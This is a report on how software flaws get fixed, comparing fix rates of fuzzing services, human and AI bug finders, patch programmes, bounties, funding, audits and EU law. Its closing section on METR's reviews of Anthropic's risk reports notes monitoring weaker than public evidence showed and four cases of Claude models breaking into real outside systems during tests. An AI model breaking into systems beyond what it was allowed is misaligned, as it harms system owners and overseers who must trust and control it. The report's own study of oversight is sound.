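|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2016–2020 | Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 (counted February 2022) | Google's team of security researchers | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Google's AI agent for finding flaws | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | Fuzzing set up with AI | 62 | 36 | 58% |
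| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Automated fuzzing of the Linux kernel | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed, to November 2026 | AI findings that a security firm had checked | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | Engineers at Trail of Bits using OpenAI's models | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, to June 2025 | AI agent that reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
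| Anthropic, direct, to November 2026 | AI findings sent without an outside check | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

### What explains the differences?

Lbath's team warns against attributing fixes to the reporting method alone, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Microsoft, Apple and Google, which can all afford security staff, received 64% of Project Zero's reports. OSS-Fuzz reports bugs of every kind, and *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) found that 52% of them mainly make a program crash or run out of resources. FuzzingBrain sent more than 40 of its 62 reports in January 2026 and counted the fixes in February, so its 58% fix rate would probably have risen with time.

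The age of Anthropic's reports doesn't explain their low figures, though. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, developers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

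False alarms can't explain much of the difference in fix rates either. Developers fixed 25% of the flaws that security firms had reviewed for Anthropic and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. For false alarms alone to cause that gap, only about one in five of the direct reports could be real, yet the firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they checked. The review itself may help, because the firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report. But Anthropic also prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws for review, and developers may be more willing to fix those.

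Linux allows a closer comparison because its developers received reports from both syzbot and Project Zero in the same years. They fixed 26% of syzbot's reports within 90 days. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, lists 25 Linux flaws that developers had fixed, 24 of them within 90 days. His list leaves out 30 of Project Zero's 376 reports, mostly because nobody had fixed them. Even if all 30 were about Linux and none was fixed within 90 days, the 90-day share would be 44% (24 of 55).

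The owner is the same in this comparison, but syzbot sent hundreds of times as many reports, and a bug that a fuzzer finds in a kernel can be hard to reproduce. In one Linux kernel fuzzing effort that Ding and Le Goues describe, only 41 of 132 bugs were reproducible.

### Testing inside the project

Google runs OSS-Fuzz for open-source projects that are widely used or important to the world's computer systems. A project's developers write fuzz targets, functions that feed the fuzzer's input to part of the program. The fuzzer changes an existing input slightly and runs the program on the result. If the new input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it to modify again, so it gradually explores more of the program.

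When an input makes the program fail, the service handles most of the paperwork:

1. It checks that the failure is not a duplicate.
2. It cuts the input down to the part that matters.
3. It narrows down which changes to the code caused the failure.
4. It files a private report for the developers, with the input attached.
5. It runs the input again from time to time and marks the bug as fixed when the failure stops.

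The report becomes public 30 days after the fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

In Ding and Le Goues's data, bugs took a median of five days to find and 5.3 days to fix. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) found a median of two days from detection to fix in a larger set of 44,102 reports. Speed is probably part of the appeal for developers, who can repair a change while they still remember it. A study cited in *Raise or Check?* (2026) classed 77% of OSS-Fuzz's bugs as recently introduced.

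However, Keller and colleagues also found that the median bug had been in the code for 324 days. The two studies date bugs differently. Ding and Le Goues date a bug from the version in which OSS-Fuzz first detected the failure, while Keller and colleagues trace the repaired lines back to the change that probably introduced the bug. Some of the older bugs may have gone unnoticed until somebody wrote a fuzz target that could reach them. Google (2024) stresses that even code developers already fuzz needs new kinds of fuzz targets.

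With automatic re-testing, the finder and the developer don't have to argue about whether a fix works. The check is imperfect because a failure can also stop when developers remove a feature or change something unrelated. It also works badly for flaky bugs, which appear only some of the time. Developers had left 86% of these unfixed, compared with 12% of other bugs.

Projects that join OSS-Fuzz have developers willing to write and maintain fuzz targets, so they might fix more bugs than average even without it. The work continues after they join, as about 9% of OSS-Fuzz's attempts to build the software fail, according to research described in *Raise or Check?*. Bugs also tend to arrive in bursts, which can overwhelm a team that expected a few at a time.

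### A proven report with a deadline

Project Zero's researchers investigate a product, show that a flaw is real and report it privately to the product's owner. The owner has 90 days to release a fix, plus a 14-day grace period if it confirms that the fix will be ready within those 14 days. If the owner meets the 90-day deadline, the team keeps the details private for another 30 days so that users can install the fix (Willis, 2025). If the owner misses the deadline, the team publishes the details anyway.

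Owners mostly met the 90-day deadline. Of the 346 fixed flaws in Schoen's list, 85% had a fix by day 90, and 5% took longer than the grace period. The average time to fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Schoen cautions that owners may handle these reports faster than most, because they trust the team and know it will publish.

In 2025, the team began a trial of announcing each report within a week, naming the product and the deadline. The announcements are meant to alert companies that build on the affected software and will need to pass on the fix. NVIDIA, for example, could benefit from such warnings because its NemoClaw is built around OpenClaw.

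Big Sleep, a collaboration between Project Zero and Google DeepMind, follows the same policy. Its first 20 findings were in open-source software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Its 94% suggests that developers will fix flaws found by AI as reliably as those found by people, at least when the reports are few and well chosen. It is weak evidence of how developers would respond if Google sent 5,000 reports.

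The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median reached 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on only six weeks of data and 28 cases. The medians leave out flaws that vendors never fixed.

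Vendors may be timing their fixes to the deadline. The median time to fix is a little under the 120-day deadline at the Zero Day Initiative, while the average was 61 days under Project Zero's 90-day limit. The two programmes deal with different products, so a shorter deadline might not speed up the Zero Day Initiative's vendors by as much as this difference suggests.

Google's Chrome team is faster, with a median time to fix a flaw reported by an outsider of 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system, the median was between 16 and 26 days. The records don't show why these flaws were fixed sooner, but the reports may have contained better proof or described simpler flaws.

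Much of the delay comes after developers have fixed the flaw. In Schoen's sample, Chrome's developers took an average of five days to put a fix in the public code and another 25 to release it. For WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari, the averages were 12 days and 61 days. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes from the public code so that attackers have less time to study them before the release. Their fixes were in the public code for an average of 21 days before release.

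A company that searches its own code can fix flaws without having to persuade anyone else to act. SecurityWeek reports that Google used AI to search Chrome and fixed 1,072 security flaws in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. That figure counts only fixes, so it doesn't show what share of its findings Google fixed.

### Reports that come with a patch

A finder can also do some of the owner's work. In Patch the Planet, a joint programme between Trail of Bits and OpenAI, a Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on a project, checks the flaws the AI finds and writes fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first 37 merged patches and says the engineers also added tests and fuzzing tools.

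The programme's fix rate was only 24%, but most of its reports did not come with a patch. In a slightly earlier count, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 flaws and written patches for 679. Developers had accepted 472 of these patches (70%), and the other 207 were still open. Nobody had yet written a fix for the remaining 1,376 flaws.

Supplying a patch therefore seems to make a fix much more likely, although the engineers may have started with flaws that were easy to repair or that maintainers cared about most. The programme has its own backlog because writing patches takes skilled labour. Some projects also have many findings to work through, such as Scapy, a tool for handling network traffic, which has well over a hundred on the Trail of Bits list.

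FuzzingBrain also often proposes a patch, and says that the fastest way to get a fix is a well-written report with a small example that triggers the flaw and a suggested repair. But its results varied widely between projects. The developers of the printing system CUPS had fixed all six flaws it reported, while those of BlueZ, which provides Bluetooth on Linux, had fixed none of five. A good report can make a flaw easier to fix, but a developer still needs time to fix it.

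Patches need careful review as well. In earlier research, Li and Paxson found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability. Lbath's team also cites a benchmark on which a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while trying to fix old ones. A maintainer who accepts patches from strangers to save time could let in new flaws, including deliberate ones.

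### What do bug bounties buy?

A bug bounty mainly attracts people who might otherwise look for flaws elsewhere. Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, examined the histories of 82 programmes with 2,504 contributors. They found that contributors who were attached to a particular project had different motives from those who were not. A reward probably matters most to people with no attachment to the project, since its regular users and developers have other reasons to report a flaw.

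Bounties are far from universal. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) notes that the two largest platforms hosted about 3,300 programmes worldwide, while the United States alone had more than 70,000 software businesses. It also notes that invalid and duplicate reports waste effort. Curl's maintainers ended their bounty for a similar reason.

The reward for reporting a flaw normally goes to the finder, while the owner has to pay for the repair, and genuine reports can go unfixed. On HackerOne, companies judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine, but they had fixed only 130 of its 1,060 reports by June 2025. Some fixes may have come later.

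Google and GitHub now require proof with bounty reports, although Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether this helps. Requiring proof should at least filter out guesses, but a project that already has more valid reports than it can fix would still gain little from a bounty.

### Contacts, advisories and updates

Someone who finds a flaw needs a private way to report it to somebody who can act on it. Without one, they can only keep quiet or post the flaw where attackers can read it. For a small project, a dedicated address or private form is enough, as long as someone with permission to change the code reads the messages.

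Somebody also has to tell users about the flaws. Ding and Le Goues found CVE records for only 98 of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz had reported, although thousands of the reported bugs were severe. Security tools that rely on CVE numbers would have missed the rest. Developers may not know how to request a record or why it matters, so a project should decide in advance who is authorised to publish advisories.

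Finally, users have to install the fix. In research cited by Lbath and colleagues, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Companies can take more than six months to install a fix for ordinary desktop software on 90% of their machines.

Automatic updates are riskier for agent plugins because an update can add malware, as one did with postmark-mcp. Waiting two weeks to install updates would have protected users from that attack, but it would also have left any known flaw unfixed for two weeks longer. One compromise is to install security fixes immediately and delay everything else, although an attacker can label a malicious update as a security fix.

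### Reporting flaws in agent software

OpenClaw now has most of these arrangements, including maintainers who work on security and a security policy that tells people how to report flaws. By 30 April 2026, it had published 41% of the reports it had received, or 95% of those it had not rejected as invalid. So whether OpenClaw deals with most of its flaws depends heavily on whether those rejections were right.

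A skill registry can delete malware without the author's help, but publishing a warning doesn't guarantee that the registry will act on it. The omnicogg skill was still on ClawHub weeks after a security company exposed it.

The author normally has to fix an accidental flaw in a skill or in an MCP server that people install from GitHub. Many of these servers have only one or two contributors, and if those people have stopped maintaining them, even a good report may go unread. A company that hosts an MCP server can fix it for every user at once, but outsiders can't read the code to check the fix.

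Before installing a harness or plugin, users can look for a security policy, a private reporting channel, past advisories and automated tests that run on each change. A policy file is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can copy one from another project. It is more reassuring if maintainers have promptly fixed flaws that outsiders reported.

Organised reporting has already covered some of the software that agents run on. Trail of Bits found many flaws in vLLM, a program for running open-weight models. Several let a user send a small image or video with settings that made the program expand it into an enormous amount of data. Another corrupted the memory of a process that handles speech.

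### What fuzzing misses in agents

Fuzzing could find some of the flaws in vLLM, since a fuzzer can detect memory corruption, running out of memory, crashes, hangs and violations of rules that developers have written into the code. It can't detect a flaw that leaves the program running normally unless somebody has specified what should not happen.

Many flaws in agent harnesses don't cause a crash. For example, OpenClaw's messaging adapters accepted a stranger who had copied an approved person's changeable name. Developers could add a rule that the program must stop if a message from an unapproved sender reaches the model, and a fuzzer could then search for ways to break that rule. But someone has to state the rule correctly. The existing test in OpenClaw's Telegram adapter counted the unsafe behaviour as correct, so a fuzzer using the same rule would have reported nothing.

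Other flaws are easier to turn into a rule that a test can check, such as whether a tool opens a file outside its permitted folder or runs a command that came from untrusted text. FuzzingBrain found three flaws in other software that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, so automated testing can find more than memory errors. People still have to judge design choices, such as giving an agent control of the whole computer by default.

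Prompt injection is hard to test for, even with a clear rule, because the model may obey a hidden instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time. If developers change nothing and repeat it five times, there is a 59% chance that all five attempts fail and the flaw appears to be fixed. They would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Flaws reported in an agent's behaviour may therefore go unfixed, like most of OSS-Fuzz's flaky bugs.

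## What have funding, commissioned audits and legal duties added?

Paying people to maintain public code seems to improve its security, though the best evidence comes from a single project, OpenSSL. Later funders are easier to judge by the grants they make than by the flaws those grants remove. Commissioned audits find some serious flaws but miss others. Since September 2026, European law has required companies to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but it places few duties on people who give their software away.

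### Heartbleed and the money that followed

Heartbleed was a missing length check in OpenSSL. To confirm that a secure connection still works, one computer can send a short message and state its length, and the other computer returns the message. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the actual length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords and private keys.

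Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, reached users in March 2012 and became public on 7 April 2014. Walden (2020) reports in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* that OpenSSL had no full-time developers at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Almost 1,500 reported problems were waiting for attention, and the project had no policy for handling vulnerabilities. Yet an estimated 24–55% of popular websites with secure connections were exposed to the flaw.

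Companies that had relied on OpenSSL for free then began to pay. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) to fund open-source projects that the internet depends on. According to OpenForum Europe, 19 companies promised almost $4 million. Internet News' *OpenSSL Security Proves Many Eyes Approach* (2014) put the total at $5.4 million by June. Besides OpenSSL, the Linux Foundation chose to fund OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, and NTP, which keeps computers' clocks accurate.

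At OpenSSL, the money paid for a code audit and two full-time developers, Stephen Henson and Andy Polyakov, whom Threatpost describes as the project's first. Donations paid for two more.

The fund was small compared with the amount of code that needed attention. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, $5.4 million buys 36 years of work. That could make a real difference to a dozen projects, but if it were spread over 1,000, roughly the number Anthropic chose to scan in 2026, each would get about 13 days of work.

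### Did OpenSSL become safer?

Walden counted the vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL up to the end of 2019.

| Period | Vulnerabilities | Average per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.63 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

The strongest evidence that OpenSSL became safer is that people removed more old flaws from 2014 to 2016 than in the project's whole earlier history. Of the 91 vulnerabilities from those three years, 86 were in code written before Heartbleed.

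The other five are weaker evidence that the new code was good. Flaws in OpenSSL last 2,602 days on average, so by the end of 2016 people would normally have found only about 17% of the flaws in code written steadily since Heartbleed. At that rate, five discoveries would imply about 30 flaws in the new code. The true number may be lower, because many more people than usual were looking.

After 2016, reports fell back to about seven a year, the same as in the four years before Heartbleed. Matt Caswell, an OpenSSL developer, told SecurityWeek that researchers' interest after Heartbleed caused the peak and better code caused the later fall. Waning interest could also explain the fall in reports. It is less likely to explain the drop in severity, since the remaining researchers would presumably still have preferred to find serious flaws, but 22 vulnerabilities are a small sample.

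From July 2014, the project also required a core team member to approve every change, and from 2017 it required at least two people to do so. Developers removed about 11% of the code, including support for old, insecure protocols, and increased the number of automated tests from 42 to 152. Changes per month rose from about 46 to about 169.

Other things changed in 2014 besides OpenSSL's funding. Google and the OpenBSD project each made a competing version of OpenSSL, and the Zero Day Initiative was paying researchers for flaws. Google's OSS-Fuzz service later began testing the code automatically and is credited in nine vulnerability records. Walden's method detects sudden breaks in a trend, so it can show that OpenSSL changed after Heartbleed but can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the attention.

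However, the timing suggests that funding played a part. Public attention peaked in April 2014, but the major clean-up of the code began in February 2015, after the project had hired developers and agreed on its policies. Volunteers might eventually have done the same work, although they had let the backlog grow for years. Caswell later said that nearly all the initial funding had ended, so a project that needs permanent staff may have to find new money every few years.

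### What later funders pay for

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation body, took over from the CII in 2020. Its Alpha-Omega project, which Microsoft and Google began funding in 2022, has paid for security staff at organisations such as the Python Software Foundation. Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency, set up in 2022, contracts maintainers to do specific work on widely used software and has also supported audits and bug bounties.

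These funders address a weakness OpenSSL had before Heartbleed, when nobody was paid to deal with security. A security developer still in the job two years later is a real outcome, because that person can answer reports and write fixes. Grant size measures only spending, and a count of fixed flaws can mislead because some projects would have fixed them anyway. A better test would compare funded projects with similar applicants that narrowly missed out.

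Much of what these bodies announce is less directly tied to results than paying someone's salary. In November 2026, the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* announced three new members, a partnership on AI security standards and a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. The guide could be useful, but a maintainer already overwhelmed by reports may have more need of another person to help.

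Agent software has also had a dedicated body since 9 December 2025, when the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation with three projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol; goose, an agent harness from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to programming agents. Its main members include Anthropic, Block, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Deutscher (2026) reports in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that it had ten projects by October 2026. One of the latest is Agent Skills, Anthropic's standard format for skills.

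Techzine calls the Model Context Protocol (MCP) "far from secure" and says making it safer is an obvious task for the foundation. A safer protocol could help every server that uses it. One of the foundation's seven working groups covers security and privacy, and aims to set an industry benchmark for running agents securely. The foundation has also published a guide to hardening MCP servers on its blog.

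But maintaining a format for skills is different from checking the tens of thousands of skills that strangers have written in it. OpenClaw has its own foundation, and most plugin authors have no institution supporting them. The companies that lead the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups also sell agents or the services that run them. They have the necessary expertise but may be reluctant to adopt rules that would make their products harder to use.

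### What commissioned audits find

In a commissioned audit, somebody pays specialists to examine a project for a fixed period. This guarantees that competent people will look at the code.

The CII-funded audit covered OpenSSL 1.1.0 in 2016. Its auditors reported two flaws that might have let attackers run their own code and two that might have let them crash the program. Only one OpenSSL vulnerability record credits that team. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits, commissioned an audit of version 1.1.1. Those auditors found two flaws that could crash the program, and the developers fixed both before release.

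These audits therefore account for very few of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities. Counting records slightly understates what they found, because a flaw that developers fix before release may never get a record. Auditors also recommended general improvements, such as checking more consistently whether an operation had succeeded. Such changes can prevent flaws that nobody has found.

An audit can miss a serious flaw even in a well-run project. In 2022, OSTIF arranged for Trail of Bits to audit curl, which led to two CVE records. The audit missed a dangerous memory error that had been in the code since 2020 and that a researcher reported in 2023. The auditors had limited time, so a clean audit report offers only modest reassurance.

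Audits are most useful when the project has people to act on them. OpenSSL's new developers could fix what the auditors found and keep working after the audit ended. For a volunteer with no spare time, the same report would add more unpaid work. For a harness that changes as fast as OpenClaw, the money for an audit might be better spent on a permanent reviewer.

### Does the program match the reviewed code?

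Signed releases and reproducible builds can help users check that the program they run was built from the code that auditors examined.

A developer signs a release by adding a digital signature that matches one exact file. Users can then confirm that the file came from someone with the developer's secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show what source code went into the file.

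A reproducible build lets other people check that a published program was built from its source code. The project publishes the exact tools and settings it used, and removes anything that would vary between builds, such as the current time. Anyone can then build the program and compare their copy with the published one, bit by bit. If the two match, everything in the published program came from the source code or the build tools.

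A signature would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan published the releases. Rebuilding the program from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor. Someone who compared that package with the public repository could have noticed the extra script, but release packages often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so people were used to seeing differences.

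How many agent projects sign their releases or make their builds reproducible is unclear. Neither technique would cover a whole agent anyway:

- **Skills:** There is usually nothing to build. A signature can identify the publisher, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious skill.
- **Hosted MCP servers:** Users can't compare the running program with its source, because it is on someone else's computer.
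- **Open-weight models:** A signature can confirm that the file is the one the developer published. Reproducing the weights would mean repeating the training.

Attestation, in which a computer produces signed evidence of what it is running, is a possible answer for hosted software. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed an open attestation standard called TRACE and gave it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, says it is meant for AI agents. TRACE could eventually let customers confirm that a company runs the version that auditors examined. Customers would still have to trust the hardware makers, and the standard is too new for there to be much evidence of how well it works in practice.

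### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the European market. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July. The guidance is not binding, but regulators will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

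Manufacturers must now tell the authorities about severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to TechInformed, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

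This duty applies only after attackers have started using a flaw, and it does not require anyone to search for flaws. From 2027, manufacturers will also have to test their products, fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years, and keep a list of the components they use. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. That could bring paid labour to projects that companies currently use for free.

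The Act treats open-source software more lightly. The European Commission says that supplying free software without making money from it does not count as commercial activity, and that people who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

Organisations that support open-source software over the long term may be "open-source software stewards" under the Cyber Resilience Act. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* says that only a legal body, such as a foundation or company, can qualify, and only if the software is intended for commercial activities. Stewards must have a policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities. OpenSSF adds that they must report vulnerabilities and cooperate with regulators. According to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*, however, they do not face administrative fines.

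The table applies these rules to agent software. Courts and regulators have yet to test most of them.

| Who | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A foundation that gives away a harness for others to use commercially | Steward |
| A company that sells a product containing that harness | Manufacturer, responsible for the whole product |
| A person who publishes a free plugin | No duties |
| A person or company that sells a plugin | Manufacturer |
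| A site that hosts other people's models or skills | No duties merely for hosting them |

Free software can become commercial if users have to pay for it indirectly. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Open-Source Software* (2026) gives the example of a project that offers updates only to donors. Sponsorship alone does not make software commercial, so OpenClaw's foundation would probably still be a steward if it accepted company money.

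The exemptions are reasonable, since many volunteers would stop publishing their work if it exposed them to legal penalties. The Act instead puts most of the cost on companies that profit from the software. As a result, someone who buys a product built on OpenClaw is better protected than someone who installs OpenClaw at home with a dozen free skills, because the second person gets the skills directly from their authors rather than through a manufacturer. The Act also defines software as computer code, so it is unclear how it applies to a skill written entirely in prose, even one that is sold.

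The reporting duty is less than three months old, so there has been little time to see whether it leads to faster fixes. It would also be useful for the Commission to create a voluntary scheme for certifying the security of open-source software, as the Act allows. The Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), says such schemes would help manufacturers check the free components they use. If those manufacturers paid for the checks, the money could fund audits of projects that nobody examines today.

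### Publication in place of paperwork

The EU's AI Act goes further in treating publication as a substitute for other kinds of oversight. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information about how to use it. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that includes the largest models by default.

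A similar exemption applies to tools. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, normally have to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs, but people who publish a tool under a free licence do not. The maker can read the code of a free harness without such an agreement, so the exemption makes sense as long as the maker reads it.

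The exchange is less equal for models. Technical documentation covers how a developer trained and tested a model, which outsiders can't work out from the weights. A regulator could therefore know less about an exempt open-weight model than about a closed one of the same size. In return, anyone can test the open model without permission. That may be enough for a small model with few dangerous abilities, and the Act still applies the full duties to the most powerful ones.

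### What reviewers with private access can learn

Even when an AI model's code and weights are public, some important evidence about it is private, including training records, internal monitoring and test transcripts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed such evidence at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

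The three reviewers read the internal version of the report and thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report could have criticised its reasoning but could not have known about those examples.

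The reviewers' access was still narrow, as they saw no evidence beyond the internal report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks before publication.

METR then got much broader access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

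The public can't check much of the evidence behind the broader study. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its findings depended on them. This is more candid than redacting evidence without saying so, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

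Private review can also lead to corrections. By September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing evidence for an outsider was enough to expose a gap that people who had read only the company's first announcement could not have known about.
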